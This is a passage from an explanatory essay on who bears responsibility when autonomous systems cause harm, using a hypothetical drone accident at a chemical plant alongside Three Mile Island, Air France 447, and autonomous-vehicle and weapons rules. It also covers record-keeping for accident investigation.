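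Delegation also probably does not hand over the whole decision. The drone selected the spot, but the shift manager chose to let it fly near scaffolds, and the engineer chose what to put in the manual. Each of them had authority over something that contributed to the accident. The remaining question is whether any of those choices deserves blame.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for "meaningful human control", a phrase that came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Neither condition requires a person to steer the machine or approve each action.

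Tracking means that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, in a range of circumstances, not only in those that occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It was right only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

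The drone fails this condition because it would have hovered in the same place whether the plywood was loose or bolted down, and whether the fitter was below or at lunch. Yet it did follow the grant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can track the reasons closest to it perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. The drone tracked the rule against flying over people but not the rule's purpose, which was to keep people from getting hurt.

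Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the machine to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it. The engineer understood the downdraught but assumed that the plant would decide where it was safe to fly. The shift manager accepted responsibility for the flight but thought the drone was harmless at that distance. Neither met both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case with the same structure, in which programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but leave its use to commanders who overestimate it.

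By this account nobody had meaningful control of the drone, so the fitter has no one to blame, but the missing test result in the manual can be repaired. If the manual had included it, the shift manager could have understood the danger, and responsibility would trace back to her decision to fly there, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing is mainly a way to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* similarly puts less weight on finding someone to blame than on closing a "control-gap" by building systems whose risk is morally acceptable.

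The two conditions don't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the machine must respond to them, so somebody still has to decide both. Meeting the conditions also doesn't make an act right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

Engineers also need something they can build or measure, so *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes system properties, including that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with measurements of their behaviour in partially automated cars. It makes sense to use both, because a driver can feel in control of a car without being able to change what it does.

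### The nearest person

After the accident at the plant, the easiest person to blame is the operator, who was watching the screen when the plywood slid off. Elish (2019) warns about this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

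One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in a tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without "human failures", although it also found systemic problems. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

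Elish's second case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Elish argues that autopilot certification encourages people to blame pilots in cases like this. The autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failure in the interaction between the two looks like the pilot's failure.

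Whether the drone's operator is answerable depends on whether they had time to act. One second is too short for most people to react, so blaming the operator would make them a moral crumple zone. If the sheet had flapped for half a minute while the operator read messages, the operator would deserve some of the blame. The Tempe crash was a mixed case, because the operator wasn't watching the road but Uber had designed a job that made inattention likely. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

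Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a related tendency among investigators to stop looking for causes once they find a person close to the failure.

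David Woods, who studied mode confusion with Sarter, examines how the job puts operators in this position before any accident. He and his colleagues describe a nuclear plant whose managers ordered staff to follow written procedures word for word, though the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. If things went badly, staff were at fault whether they had departed from the procedures or followed a bad one. They were responsible for the outcome but had no authority over how to do the work.

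Software that gives advice can create the same double bind. Operators are wrong if they reject advice that turns out to be correct, follow advice that turns out to be mistaken, or rightly distrust the advice but then fail to solve the problem themselves.

At the chemical plant, the manager might tell the operator to prevent accidents but to interrupt the drone only when it breaks a limit. The operator would then lack the authority to stop it beside the scaffold before the plywood moved. On Woods's analysis, the manager should either let the operator stop the drone on suspicion, without penalty for unfinished work, or not hold the operator responsible for such hazards.

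### How rules divide the burden

Legislators and officials have mostly left the philosophy alone and assigned duties in advance.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company, for how the car drives; the person in the driving seat, for taking over and for other duties | Law since May 2024; in 2025 the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
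| California's notices of noncompliance | The manufacturer, for traffic violations by its driverless cars | In use since July 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The provider, for making human oversight possible | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Designers, for leaving room for human judgment; commanders and operators, for using weapons with care | The 2023 text, which the president has ordered the Pentagon to revise |

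The British Act separates the meanings of "answer" most clearly. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for how it drives but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. The company behind the car can be fined or lose its authorisation if the car drives badly, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information. Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

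This keeps the person in the seat from being blamed for failures they had little control over, at least until the car asks them to take over. Their immunity generally ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out. The length of that period matters a great deal, because drivers who respond slowly could become answerable for a situation they don't yet understand.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Officers can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice carries no fine, but it gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles evidence for restricting the manufacturer's permit. How much the notice deters a company depends on whether the department acts on it.

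Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to what Woods asks for. But neither article determines who pays or who goes to court after an accident. A company could appoint an overseer, give them 50 machines to watch, and blame them when something goes wrong. The overseer's best defence would be that the company had not given them the means the law requires.

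An amendment postponed these duties shortly before many of them were due to apply, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as safety components of electricity and water networks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft because they have their own safety laws. The EU is dealing with machinery through the Machinery Regulation.

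The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment. American officials have said that it varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control.

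### Can a commander judge in advance?

A commander may set a weapon's target profile, area and time limit, and the weapon may then pick a target without further human approval. People disagree about whether the commander has exercised enough judgment over that attack.

The legal scholar Mark Roorda, as reported by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are clearly to blame if they use it elsewhere. *Meaningful human command* (2023) develops a similar idea, the "advance control directive". It borrows from medicine, where patients can write down, before they become too ill to choose, which treatments they would accept. A commander could likewise decide in advance, with time to think and take legal advice, instead of in the seconds before an attack.

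Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell argue that a person must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. The facts that made an attack lawful in the morning may have changed by the afternoon. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because a patient decides about their own body while a commander decides about other people's. Defenders of human judgment do not have to claim that it is infallible. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) opens his case for human judgment with his own Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009.

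Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's claim that control doesn't have to be close in time, but doubt that following today's procedures is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that the enemy could take it over, whether anyone could switch it off at once, and how well its operators are trained. A general may be unable to assess all this, even if it is the general's duty to do so.

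Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly the facts change. If events that would make the attack wrong occur at random at an average rate of *μ* per hour, the chance of at least one within *t* hours of the commander's decision is

1 − e^(−*μt*).

Suppose, using invented rates, that a civilian craft matching a naval gun's target profile turns up over open water once in 1,000 hours. The chance of one appearing during a ten-minute activation is then about 0.02%. If a civilian lorry matching a munition's profile turns up over a town once an hour, the chance is about 15% in ten minutes and 1.7% in one minute. The case for relying on judgment in advance is therefore much stronger for the gun than for the munition, and a shorter time limit can partly replace a later decision. The formula leaves out mistakes in the original order, such as a badly chosen profile.

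Having a person supervise a weapon doesn't necessarily settle who is answerable for what it does. Burak Oktenli, in an opinion piece for the Modern War Institute, argues that if a weapon acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". He wants a mechanism outside the AI system that holds an irreversible strike for a limited time and aborts it unless a person approves. The machine could still reposition itself or collect data without approval. This mechanism suits attack better than defence, because a naval gun that aborts when nobody responds lets an incoming missile hit the ship.

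American policy may be moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine. The doctrine envisions a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

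On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new text seems to have become public by early October. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

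### Records of authority

Investigators can apply any of these rules only if they can find out who held authority at the relevant moment. For the drone, they would need six kinds of record.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The grant, with the author and time of every change | What the drone was allowed to do, and who decided that |
| Software version and mode | How the drone would respond to a command |
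| Each command, its source, and any change the gate made | Who or what was moving the drone |
| Questions, answers, stop commands and lease renewals | Who could still have intervened |
| Sensor data and a copy of the operator's screen | What the drone detected and what the operator could see |
| Manuals, test reports and training records | What each person knew or should have known |

Existing rules require some of these records. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to record when they switch on or off, when they ask the driver to take over and when the driver overrides them. California requires driverless cars to preserve sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That data may show what the car detected, but the decision to let the car use that road could have been made months earlier. Records of changes to a grant of authority take up little space,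 so the shift manager could easily keep them for years.

The clocks also have to agree closely enough to show which event came first. Suppose the operator's station records a takeover at 14:32:07.0 and the drone records an impact at 14:32:07.4. If each clock may be wrong by 0.3 seconds, the two could differ by 0.6 seconds, which is more than the 0.4 seconds between the records, so nobody can tell whether the operator had control when the drone hit something. Investigators can establish the order of two events only if the recorded gap between them is larger than the combined error of the clocks.

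The company that keeps the records may have reasons to hide them. In 2024 Cruise admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about its San Francisco crash that left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A machine can make tampering detectable by adding to each log entry a code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. The company could still rewrite the entire log undetected unless it regularly sends the latest code to someone outside.

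To explain the fitter's broken arm, investigators would need to know why the shift manager let the drone fly so close to the scaffold. They would have to compare the engineer's test report with the manual the shift manager received. Even a perfect flight log would show little more than that the drone stayed within its limits and the operator reacted a second too late.
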